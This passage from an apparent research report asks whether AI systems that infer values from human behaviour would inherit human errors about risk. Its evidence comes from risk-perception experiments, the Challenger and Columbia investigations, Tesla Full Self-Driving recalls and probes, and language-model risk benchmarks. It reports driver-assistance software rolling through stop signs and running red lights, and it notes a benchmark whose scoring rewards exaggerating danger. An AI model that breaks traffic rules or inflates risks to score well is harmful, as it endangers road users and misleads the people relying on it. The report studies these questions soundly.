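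A learner that assumed people used the true odds would therefore estimate that a side effect is about seven times as bad when its chance is 1 per cent as when it is 10 per cent. The error would be tenfold for someone who ignored probability completely, and even for money it would be about fourfold.

Suter and colleagues found a similar flattening within each kind of outcome, with γ lower for the more upsetting monetary losses than for the less upsetting ones. The more upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs compared with 15, so this comparison does not separate the effect of strong feelings from that of high stakes. The drugs were hypothetical, and their worst side effect was a week of memory loss, which is much less severe than being crushed by a robot arm.

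### Paying to remove a deadly risk

Sunstein and Zeckhauser studied a more serious harm, cancer from arsenic in drinking water. In an experiment at the University of Chicago, 83 law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some students read only that it was a risk of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". They later repeated the experiment with 67 law students at Harvard.

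| Students and description | Mean payment, 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean payment, 1 in 100,000 | How many times as bad the rarer cancer would seem to a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 3.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 | $241 | 5.5 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 2.5 |
| Harvard, vivid | $212 | $250 | 8.5 |

A correct learner would have a 1 in every row of the last column, since the cancer is the same at both probabilities. The error was larger with the vivid description at both universities. At Chicago this difference could easily have been due to chance. The Harvard result was statistically clearer, but the two groups that read the vivid description had only 13 and 15 students.

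The answer sheet probably caused some of the error. Students had to tick $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more. A student who weighed the odds perfectly and valued avoiding a fatal cancer at $14.2 million, the official US value of a statistical life, would pay $14.20 to remove the smaller risk and $142 to remove the larger. The nearest options are $25 and $100, so a tenfold difference shrinks to a fourfold one. Those were also the median answers to the plain description at both universities. The answer sheet explains the results for the vivid description less easily, because the median answer at Harvard was higher for the smaller risk ($200) than for the larger ($100).

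In a later class, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked the Harvard students how much they would need to be paid to accept either a certain electric shock or a 1 per cent chance of one. The deal would go ahead only if a student's price was below the experimenters', and the student would then receive the experimenters' price, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. For a shock straight after class, the median price was $50 whether the chance was 1 per cent or the shock was certain. For a shock a year later, the median was $100 for a certain shock and $50 for a 1 per cent chance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

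A learner would infer from the same-day prices that a shock is as bad as losing $50 in one case and $5,000 in the other. The groups were again small, with 12 to 23 students each. Some of the $50 may also have been payment for taking part at all. A student who wants $40 to take part in anything so unpleasant will name similar prices at any odds, which would look just like neglect of probability.

### Neglect without strong fear

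People also respond weakly to small probabilities when nothing frightening is involved. Sunstein cites a study in which the average amount people would pay for insurance did not vary between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of these numbers, and few people have any sense of whether 1 in 100,000 is a large risk.

People can give too little weight to a difference in probability even when they see both numbers side by side. In another study that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20 per cent more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. A learner would judge the injury only 40 per cent as bad from the payment for the larger cut as from the payment for the smaller one.

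Anger can have a similar effect to fear. Sunstein describes experiments comparing radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people angry at whoever is responsible, with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into homes. People saw nuclear waste as a greater threat and were more willing to act against it even when the risk was identical. The effect was almost as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk, which itself had little effect.

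Sunstein regards reactions like these as mostly errors rather than a different set of values. He also expects people to pay more attention to the odds when it is obvious what they lose by ignoring them. He mentions a study in which frequent travellers were willing to give up less money and waiting time than others to reduce the small risk of an air disaster. A worker who slows a robot arm hundreds of times a day is also often reminded of the time lost to caution, so people may neglect the odds less on the job than in a classroom.

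### Removing a risk and reducing it

Most of these experiments concern removing a risk, whereas a worker who slows a robot arm only makes a collision less likely. Sunstein reports that people will pay much more for a reduction that brings a risk to zero than for an earlier reduction of the same size. The one-step model of care omits this difference, because the worker in the model may be wrong about the starting odds but values each further reduction in proportion to its size.

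The decision weights that Suter and colleagues estimated for side effects give an idea of how much this matters if someone pays for safety in proportion to the drop in decision weight, and the learner divides the payment by the true drop in probability.

| Change in the chance of harm | Fall in decision weight | Distortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 5% to 0 | 0.67 | 13 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 0.06 | 12 |
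| 0.5% to 0 | 0.48 | 96 |

The exact figures are only illustrative, because the weights come from choices between drugs and not from payments. They suggest that the learner exaggerates the harm roughly ten times more when people remove a risk than when they halve it. Suppose one colleague slows the arm, which reduces the risk of a collision, and another refuses to enter the work area, which removes it. A learner could infer very different severities from the two, even if they have the same beliefs and the same dread.

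### Warnings and perceived benefits

Psychologists attribute the link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by how good or bad they feel about it overall. A warning about the risks of nuclear power should then also make nuclear power seem less useful, even if the warning contains no information about its benefits.

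Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported this effect in 2000. In 2022, Efendic and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read texts that described either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated both again. The table shows the average change in risk ratings after texts about benefits, and in benefit ratings after texts about risks.

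| What the texts described | Rating they did not discuss | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High risks | Benefits | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefits | +0.74 |
| High benefits | Risks | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risks | −0.14 |

The first three changes match the theory, but the fourth does not, because people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to see it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues add that their experiment does not prove that feelings cause the effect. People might instead reason from one judgement to the other, or find examples of harm easier to remember after reading about risks.

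Whatever the cause, a safety warning could make a machine seem less useful as well as more dangerous, and a learner that doesn't account for this will overestimate the harm. Ratings changed by around one point on a ten-point scale, so this is probably a smaller source of error than the neglect of probability, although nobody can convert points on a rating scale into money or hours of work.

### Odds learned from experience

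In nearly all of these experiments, people read the odds in a written description, whereas workers usually learn about a hazard by spending time near it. This can push their behaviour in the opposite direction.

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared learning about gambles from descriptions with learning from experience. Some people read descriptions of gambles, such as a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced, before making one choice that counted. People who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

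Small samples explain much of the gap. People typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, which is seven or eight times per button. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the 10 per cent loss. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) confirmed the gap in a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices and found that small samples were its largest cause. Some of the gap remained even when the outcomes people had seen matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

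An operator's history is also a small sample when accidents are rare. If one pass of a robot arm in 10,000 hits somebody, an operator who has made 2,000 passes has an 82 per cent chance of never having seen a collision. Such operators may stop slowing down, which lowers the learner's estimate of how severe a collision would be. Organisations can grow used to danger in a similar way.

In principle, averaging over a large group of operators could correct this error. If each operator took the accident rate they had seen as the true rate, the 18 per cent who had seen a collision would overestimate the danger by enough to offset the others' underestimates. In the one-step model, the average of the severities inferred from each operator would then be right, even though most of the individual estimates would be far too low. But a learner based on the most typical behaviour will still infer too low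 a severity, as will one whose recordings leave out operators who quit or changed jobs after an accident.

Descriptions can also make people treat a small risk as zero. Sunstein cites research in which people paid almost nothing to insure against risks below some probability threshold, and far more than the expected loss for risks above it. In another study, 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1 in 100.

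The experiments on sampling mostly used small sums of money, so they can't show whether a frightening injury would lose its influence on people's choices in the same way. The flood insurance records suggest that it might, since households bought cover after a flood and gradually dropped it during dry years. If so, a designer needs to know how the demonstrators learned about the danger. If new operators, fresh from a safety course, act as if collisions were ten times as likely as they are, and veterans act as if collisions were a tenth as likely, the system will infer a severity 100 times higher from the new operators than from the veterans. Designers have good reason to prefer the veterans' recordings, which lead to the lower estimate, because veterans are better at the job.

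## What accident investigations show about growing used to danger

Organisations, like individual operators, can grow used to a danger even when they notice and record many warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She studied how NASA, the US space agency, came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 with a fault that engineers had been discussing for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

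Investigators of major accidents collect dated memos, test results and minutes, which can show how people's standards slipped while the hazard barely changed.

### The O-ring history

Thiokol, a contractor, built the shuttle's two booster rockets from stacked steel segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches thick kept the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. If a joint leaked, the gas could burn through the casing and destroy the shuttle. According to the official investigation, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA and Thiokol originally expected hot gas would never touch the rings.

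The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test. The designers had calculated that rising pressure would squeeze each joint shut, but in the test it pulled the joint open by as much as 0.052 inches, which could leave the second ring unable to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos that his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors, one warning of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and the shuttle began flying in 1981 with the same basic joint.

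| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left the damage out of the readiness review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests confirmed that the second ring might not work as a backup | Reclassified the joint as one whose failure could kill the crew, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
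| February 1984 | Gas damaged the primary rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, noted that a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory, and kept flying |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, soot got past primary rings and heat reached a secondary ring | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas ate into the ring behind it | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for each of the next six flights |

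At each step, NASA and Thiokol judged new damage against what they had already accepted. In 1981 any erosion went against the original expectation. By 1984 erosion was acceptable if it stayed below a calculated maximum, with a margin of about 5 per cent. In 1985 the damage far exceeded that maximum, and managers attributed it to a leak test that had missed a ring that wasn't sealing. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that such a large error should have made them doubt the same kind of analysis for the other joints.

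Some of the ring damage came from a safety test before launch. Technicians checked the seals by blowing air into the joints, which could punch holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas reach the rings. During the first nine flights, only one of the joints between segments showed ring damage. After NASA raised the test pressure to catch bad seals more reliably, more than half of the flights had such damage. Both NASA and Thiokol knew the test could cause damage and accepted it.

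Senior managers saw less and less of the problem. In February 1985, Thiokol warned in an 18-page analysis that cold made leaks more likely. By the time the analysis reached the top-level review at NASA headquarters, it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the joints had flown. They argued that cold rubber would be slower to fill the gap. Roger Boisjoly, who led the argument, told the Rogers Commission that he couldn't quantify his concern when someone asked him to. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

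George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He also said NASA might have to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching.

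Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a booster was ready to fly, but that night he felt they had to prove it would fail, and they could not. None of the four senior officials the Commission asked, including the launch director, had heard about Thiokol's objection before the launch.

The evidence about cold was stronger than anyone in the discussion realised. Managers compared only the flights that had suffered damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The Commission drew its dividing line after seeing the data, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but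 the pattern was strong enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

### Mistake or calculated risk

Vaughan set out to refute the "amoral calculation" explanation of the Challenger launch, according to *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Psych Safety's summary of her book. In this explanation, managers under schedule and budget pressure knew the danger and overrode the engineers anyway.

NASA and Thiokol were certainly under pressure. The Rogers Commission reports that NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, which already strained its staff and equipment, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. Many contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer".

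Vaughan thinks the managers made a mistake but did not commit misconduct. In her chapter of a spaceflight history published by NASA (2006), she points out that the shuttle was still experimental and that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so an anomaly was not in itself alarming. The warnings were also hard to interpret. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some of the worst damage followed conditions that seemed unlikely to recur, such as the record cold of January 1985. Once damage became frequent, it began to look normal for the joint.

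Her account fits the years before the launch well. Thiokol and Marshall described the damage in one briefing after another, though managers who believed they were risking lives would have had good reason to keep it quiet. Headquarters heard the full history in August 1985, along with advice that it was safe to keep flying. The official who signed the 1983 waiver testified that the boosters were among the parts that people in the programme worried about least. Even Boisjoly, who had warned his bosses in July 1985 that they could lose a crew, said he had had reason to feel comfortable about flying in normal conditions.

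The final night is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Thiokol's managers had just heard their own engineers advise against launching, and the temperature was far below anything they had experience with. Pressure from NASA probably affected the outcome, though one of the managers denied that it influenced him much. It seems to have worked mainly by shifting the burden of proof, so that the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. A manager can give in to that kind of pressure without ever thinking that the crew will probably die but the schedule matters more.

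The two accounts also overlap more than the debate between them suggests. Vaughan includes production pressure in her explanation, as part of a culture in which nobody stopped the schedule to investigate a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission's view as that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The difference between "knew" and "should have known" matters for anyone trying to infer values from behaviour, because a manager who launches despite a known risk reveals something about how much they value a crew's lives against a delay, while one who should have known the risk but didn't reveals only a mistaken belief about the odds.

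### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

Seventeen years later, during the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

Under the shuttle's design, foam was not supposed to hit it, just as gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam may have come off on every mission. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Engineers had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the start and had budgeted for replacing them, so they treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The board also noted that after the Challenger accident,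 the shuttle programme's manager cited foam damage to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the programme handled risk.

Vaughan acknowledges that worried engineers left a long trail of memos about the O-rings before the Challenger accident, but she found no such trail about the foam before the Columbia accident. If nobody is worried, a learner that looks for disagreement among its demonstrators will find no sign of a problem.

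Vaughan worked for the Board and wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the Board's conclusion that they followed the same pattern is not independent support for her theory. The history of the foam strikes is still strong evidence that people at NASA grew used to something its own rules prohibited.

### Skipped checks that did no harm

Both shuttle accidents happened at one unusual organisation, but the same drift can occur in a crew of two. In May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway while trying to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while a plane is parked. A full check of the controls, which takes a few seconds, would have revealed this. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the plane's data recorder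 that the pilots had not completed this check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 take-offs.

The pilots were on board for those 175 take-offs, so it is much more likely that they had stopped believing the check would ever find anything than that they hardly cared about losing control of the aircraft. A system that learned from their behaviour would still assign almost no importance to losing control.

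Investigators looked at these take-offs only because the next one ended in a crash. The National Business Aviation Association later analysed about 144,000 flights by business aircraft, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Pilots had done only a partial check before about 16 per cent of the flights and no valid check before another 2 per cent. Nearly all of those flights must have ended safely, so someone who had read only the accident report would greatly overestimate how often skipping the check leads to disaster. Skipping it was still not worth the risk, because it saved so little time.

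The shuttle investigations have the same limitation. NASA accepted many other departures from expected performance, and investigators don't write 18-page histories of anomalies that turn out to be harmless. If engineers accepted 200 anomalies and two caused fatal accidents, they may have been right to accept most of the other 198. Accident reports can show that standards slipped, and often why, but not how often relaxing a standard was reasonable. Judging that from accidents alone would be similar to the error NASA's managers made when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings.

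### Experiments on near misses

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who hears about a lucky escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, escaped failure by luck in another, and failed in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed.

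Another experiment tested whether near misses also affect people's choices. Everyone received the same data on how likely a failure was, and one group also read Dillon and Tinsley's paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. A near miss can make people feel safer even if they could still quote the correct odds. In the one-step model of care, this would lower w, the weight someone gives to a loss, without changing the probability they state. A designer who only checked that workers knew the accident rates could therefore miss the change.

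Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. When they see it as a disaster that almost happened, they become more willing to take precautions. The soot behind the rings in January 1985 supported both readings, and Boisjoly saw a seal that had nearly failed while the official reviews recorded one that had held.

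Feeling safer after an escape can be rational. If the participants suspected that the failure rate the experimenters gave them was too high, a few escapes were a reason to lower their own estimate. But a safe record may justify only a small change. Suppose an engineer in 1981 thought that the chance of losing a shuttle was equally likely to be 1 in 25 or 1 in 100 per launch. The chance of 24 safe launches in a row is 38 per cent at the higher risk and 79 per cent at the lower one. The whole safe record up to January 1986 should therefore have made the engineer favour the lower risk by only about two to one, and the worsening damage to the rings was evidence for the higher one.

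Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Someone who survives one turn and spins the cylinder again faces the same odds on the next turn.

### What a learner would infer

In the one-step model, each level of care that an operator drops halves the inferred loss from a collision. An operator whose care around a colleague falls from 9.4 levels to 4.4 after two uneventful years therefore appears to think a collision is 32 times less serious.

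Deadlines can reduce care just as much. Suppose hitting the colleague would cause an injury as bad as losing 1,000 ordinary seconds of work. A rush order makes each second four times as valuable to the worker, but the injury no worse. The worker will sensibly take two levels less care. A learner that doesn't know about the rush order will infer that the worker cares less about the colleague.

| Worker | Levels of care dropped | Loss the learner infers (seconds) |
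|---|---|---|
| Has the odds right, no deadline | 0 | 1,000 |
| Faces a deadline that makes care four times as costly | 2 | 250 |
| Has grown used to the danger and underrates the odds eightfold | 3 | 125 |
| Both | 5 | 31 |

A deadline makes the time that precautions take more valuable, whatever the hazard, so a learner that overlooks the deadline will underestimate the severity of every hazard by the same factor. It will still compare hazards with each other correctly, but it will give too little weight to injuries relative to lost time. The effect should disappear when the rush is over. Growing used to danger, by contrast, affects only the hazards that people have faced without being harmed, so it also distorts the comparisons, and it can last for years.

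NASA's behaviour shows how large that second distortion can be. Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to fix problems it saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but never grounded the shuttle because of the O-rings before the Challenger accident. A learner that assumed NASA knew the odds would conclude that losing a shuttle to a cracked duct was far worse than losing one to a leaking O-ring joint, even though either would kill the crew.

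Schedule pressure and habit usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. NASA was increasing its flight rate during the years when it got used to the damage. Most workplaces also have both, and so do ordinary roads, where driving software can pick up its habits. A designer could compare recordings from busy and quiet weeks to estimate the effect of deadlines, but an organisation that is always behind schedule may have no quiet weeks to compare.

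Written records may help more. From December 1982, NASA's official list of critical parts listed the effect of a joint failure as loss of "mission, vehicle and crew". The engineers and managers who kept approving launches never disputed that entry. A system that learned only from their launch decisions would have inferred that a leaking joint was a minor problem. Reading the list as well would have given it good reason to doubt that estimate.

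## What tests of AI systems show about absorbed attitudes to risk

An AI system can pick up people's attitudes to danger from their behaviour, as driving software can from how people drive. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from what people write and from people's feedback on the models' answers. Investigators and researchers have mostly studied these systems in their finished form, so they can see how a system behaves around danger but often can't tell where the behaviour came from.

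### A rolling stop that engineers programmed

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping, and from October 2020 some Teslas using Full Self-Driving did the same. Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive person at the wheel. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could roll through a junction at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the owner had switched on the rolling-stop feature, the view was clear, and the software detected no moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Every road into the junction also had to have a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop.

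In January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

Engineers had programmed the rolling stop into these cars as an explicit rule, so the recall is not evidence that AI systems absorb human habits. Someone watching the cars might still have guessed that they had learned impatience from human drivers.

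The rule does show what a learner would need to know to interpret the same habit in human drivers. Suppose a full stop costs a driver two seconds. At an empty junction with a clear view, rolling through might add a 1 in 100 million chance of a crash. Rolling through then shows only that the driver considers a crash less bad than losing 200 million seconds, or about six years. A learner that can't tell what the driver saw might use the average risk for all junctions, say 1 in 100,000, and conclude that the driver considers a crash less bad than losing 200,000 seconds, or just over two days. This upper limit is 1,000 times too low, even though the driver judged the odds correctly.

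A year after the first recall, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling all 362,758 cars with Full Self-Driving. The recall notice warned that the software might "act unsafe around intersections", for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane or not stopping completely. Either behaviour could come from a programming fault or a learned habit, so its origin is unknown.

### Software trained on human driving

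In 2024 Tesla began replacing its hand-written rules for city driving with a neural network trained on video of people driving. A network like this could learn to roll through stop signs without any engineer deciding that it should.

A network that only imitates drivers might copy their rolling stops just at junctions like the ones in its training videos, because it does not need to contain any estimate of how bad a crash is. A system that used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could instead infer from the same videos that crashes are fairly harmless, and then take more risks on motorways and in car parks too.

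NHTSA has since investigated several kinds of traffic violation by Tesla's software, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the software learned any of them from human drivers. The largest investigation began in October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened it, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and 23 injuries. The most common complaints were that cars drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic.

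A misread signal or a map error seems a better explanation for these incidents than ordinary human carelessness, though NHTSA gives no cause. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. A driver in the habit of running red lights would probably do so at many junctions and would be unlikely to stop first.

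Two months later, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla how the software detects signals, what it does when its sensors and maps conflict, and how it warns the driver. The agency had counted 62 complaints by then. None of the eleven numbered requests is about the human drivers that the software learned from, so the answers could identify a faulty sensor or map without showing whether the software had absorbed a habit from those drivers. The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek counted it as one of three federal inquiries into the system.

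Two more recent cases are closer to human behaviour. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. A petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The regulator opened a review of the petition on 9 October 2026, covering about 1,000 vehicles and four reported incidents, none involving a crash.

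People often speed past schools, and software trained on human driving could well pick up the habit. But a car would also speed if its software failed to detect the sign or to register that the lower limit was in force at that hour. An investigator could tell these causes apart by comparing the software's driving with the driving in its training videos. If the software speeds most in the school zones where the recorded drivers sped most, even when the car's display shows the correct limit, it has probably learned the habit from them.

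### How to test whether severity estimates inherit human errors

Even if a system clearly copied speeding from human drivers, that would not show that it had learned the wrong severity of harm. A direct test would have to change what the drivers believe while keeping the harm the same, then measure the severity the system infers.

The carefulness gridworld, in which players spend points to avoid slipping off a cliff, could be adapted to test whether a learner absorbs people's mistakes about risk. An experimenter could tell half the players that slips are eight times as common as they are. If the learner inferred a much larger penalty for falling when it learned from these players than when it learned from the others, it would have absorbed their mistake. A second version could test for growing used to danger by recording people only after they had played a hundred runs without a fall. A third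 could test for probability neglect by making slips rarer and checking whether players became proportionally less careful.

The closest existing experiments don't answer the question, because Hanslope and Aitchison's demonstrators knew the odds, and Hong and colleagues told the learner in advance how bad the lava was. The one-step model predicts how large the errors would be, but it assumes that players weigh costs against expected harm, which real players might not do.

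### Predicting risk ratings from text

Language models first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Developers then train them further, partly on people's ratings of their answers, to make them useful assistants. This second stage is called post-training, and a model that has been through only the first stage is called a base model.

Text contains a lot of information about what people fear. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or phrase, and phrases that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. A researcher can collect people's risk ratings for some activities, fit an equation that predicts the ratings from the embeddings, and test the equation on other activities. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Sudeep Bhatia in which embeddings from language models accounted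 for a substantial part of the variation in people's risk ratings.

This is good evidence that patterns in language reflect people's sense of danger, which the psychometric surveys measured by asking them directly. But it isn't evidence that a language model values harms in the same way, because the researcher turned the embeddings into ratings with an equation fitted to human answers. Someone who has never minded spiders can likewise learn from novels that other people do, and could predict fairly well which animals they would find frightening.

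Text may also pass on errors that nearly everyone shares. A model trained on newspapers that cover homicides far more than diseases, like the two that Slovic and colleagues describe, could correctly learn that people fear homicide but also wrongly learn that it is common. If its training data also included medical statistics, it might learn the correct numbers as well, and its answer could then depend on the wording of the question.

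### Changing a model's ratings from the inside

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model's attitude to gambles of money has anything to do with its ratings of everyday risks. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Google, and worked in three steps:

1. They asked the model to choose between two gambles, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and asked again, for 3,000 choices in all. The gambles that survived most often showed what the model preferred.
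2. They asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded the activity inside its network. They then fitted an equation that predicted the preferences from this activity. The equation's coefficients form a "steering vector", a direction in the network's activity that goes with liking a gamble.
3. They added or subtracted a multiple of this vector while the model answered new questions.

Adding the vector made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The vector also shifted the model's 1-to-7 ratings of 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping, heavy drinking and plagiarism. None of these activities were used to construct the vector.

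The intervention changed how risky the model rated bungee jumping without adding any information about it, so the ratings don't depend only on facts about injuries. This resembles the affect heuristic, but the resemblance may be superficial, because the vector might make the model favour certain numbers or milder wording whatever the topic. When Zhu and colleagues steered the model towards risk and asked it to complete sentences, it used milder language, describing the theft of a cable television connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts.

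A comparison in the same experiment bears more directly on whether talking about risk is the same as having an attitude to it. Zhu and colleagues built another vector from the difference between the model's responses to words like "danger" and "peril" and its responses to words like "safety" and "refuge". In this model at least, that vector had little effect on choices between gambles. The vector based on repeated choices changed ratings most when the researchers added it at layer 8 of the network, and changed choices most at layer 39, a later stage of processing.

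The model's choices were not very human either. Neither expected value with a stable taste for money nor prospect theory matched its overall pattern of preferences. So a designer can't assume that a language model has the flattened decision weights Suter and colleagues found in students just because people with such weights wrote its training text.

### Rating a risk and being willing to take it

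*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models with questionnaires designed for people. The models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, were released between 2022 and 2024, so they are well behind current ones. One questionnaire covers ethical, financial, health, recreational and social risks. Respondents say how risky an activity seems and, separately, how likely they would be to do it.

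The models rated moral and health risks as far more serious than people do. They also rated recreational risks, such as extreme sports, as extremely serious. But their answers about whether they would take these risks were often less cautious than people's.

This resembles the split in the 2013 survey, where people rated handguns as very risky but wanted almost no reduction in the risk. A designer who judged severity by the models' risk ratings would conclude that these activities are worse than people think, while one who judged it by the models' stated willingness would often conclude the opposite.

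However, neither answer is a real choice, because a language model can't go bungee jumping and loses nothing by saying it would. Zhou and colleagues also told the models to act like a participant in a survey. A model might answer the question about riskiness with the warnings it learned to give users, and the question about willingness with a prediction of what an adventurous participant would say. The gap would then reflect two styles of answering rather than an attitude to risk.

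The scoring is also flawed, because the benchmark counts a model as more rational the riskier it rates activities and the less willing it is to take part in them. A model that rated every activity as extremely risky would get the top score for risk perception, even if most of the activities were safe. Training a model to do well on this measure could teach it to exaggerate danger.

### Separating a model's beliefs from its attitude

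A model may give a cautious answer because it estimates that harm is likely, or because it tends to avoid risk whatever its estimate. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by asking for a risk rating as well as a decision. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and 100 people on three simulated tasks.

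| Task | What the agent rated from 0 to 100 | What counted as its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone through hidden wind | Danger of the environment, rated after the flight | How often it corrected its course compared with how often it moved forward |
| Sorting emergency patients | Risk to the patient | How urgently it said the patient needed care |
| Investing money | Risk in the market | How much it put into the most volatile assets |

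Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). For each agent, they then fitted a curve that predicts its decision from its risk rating. The curve's average height across all ratings from 0 to 100 measures the agent's risk attitude, and its steepness measures how strongly the agent's decisions respond to the danger it reports.

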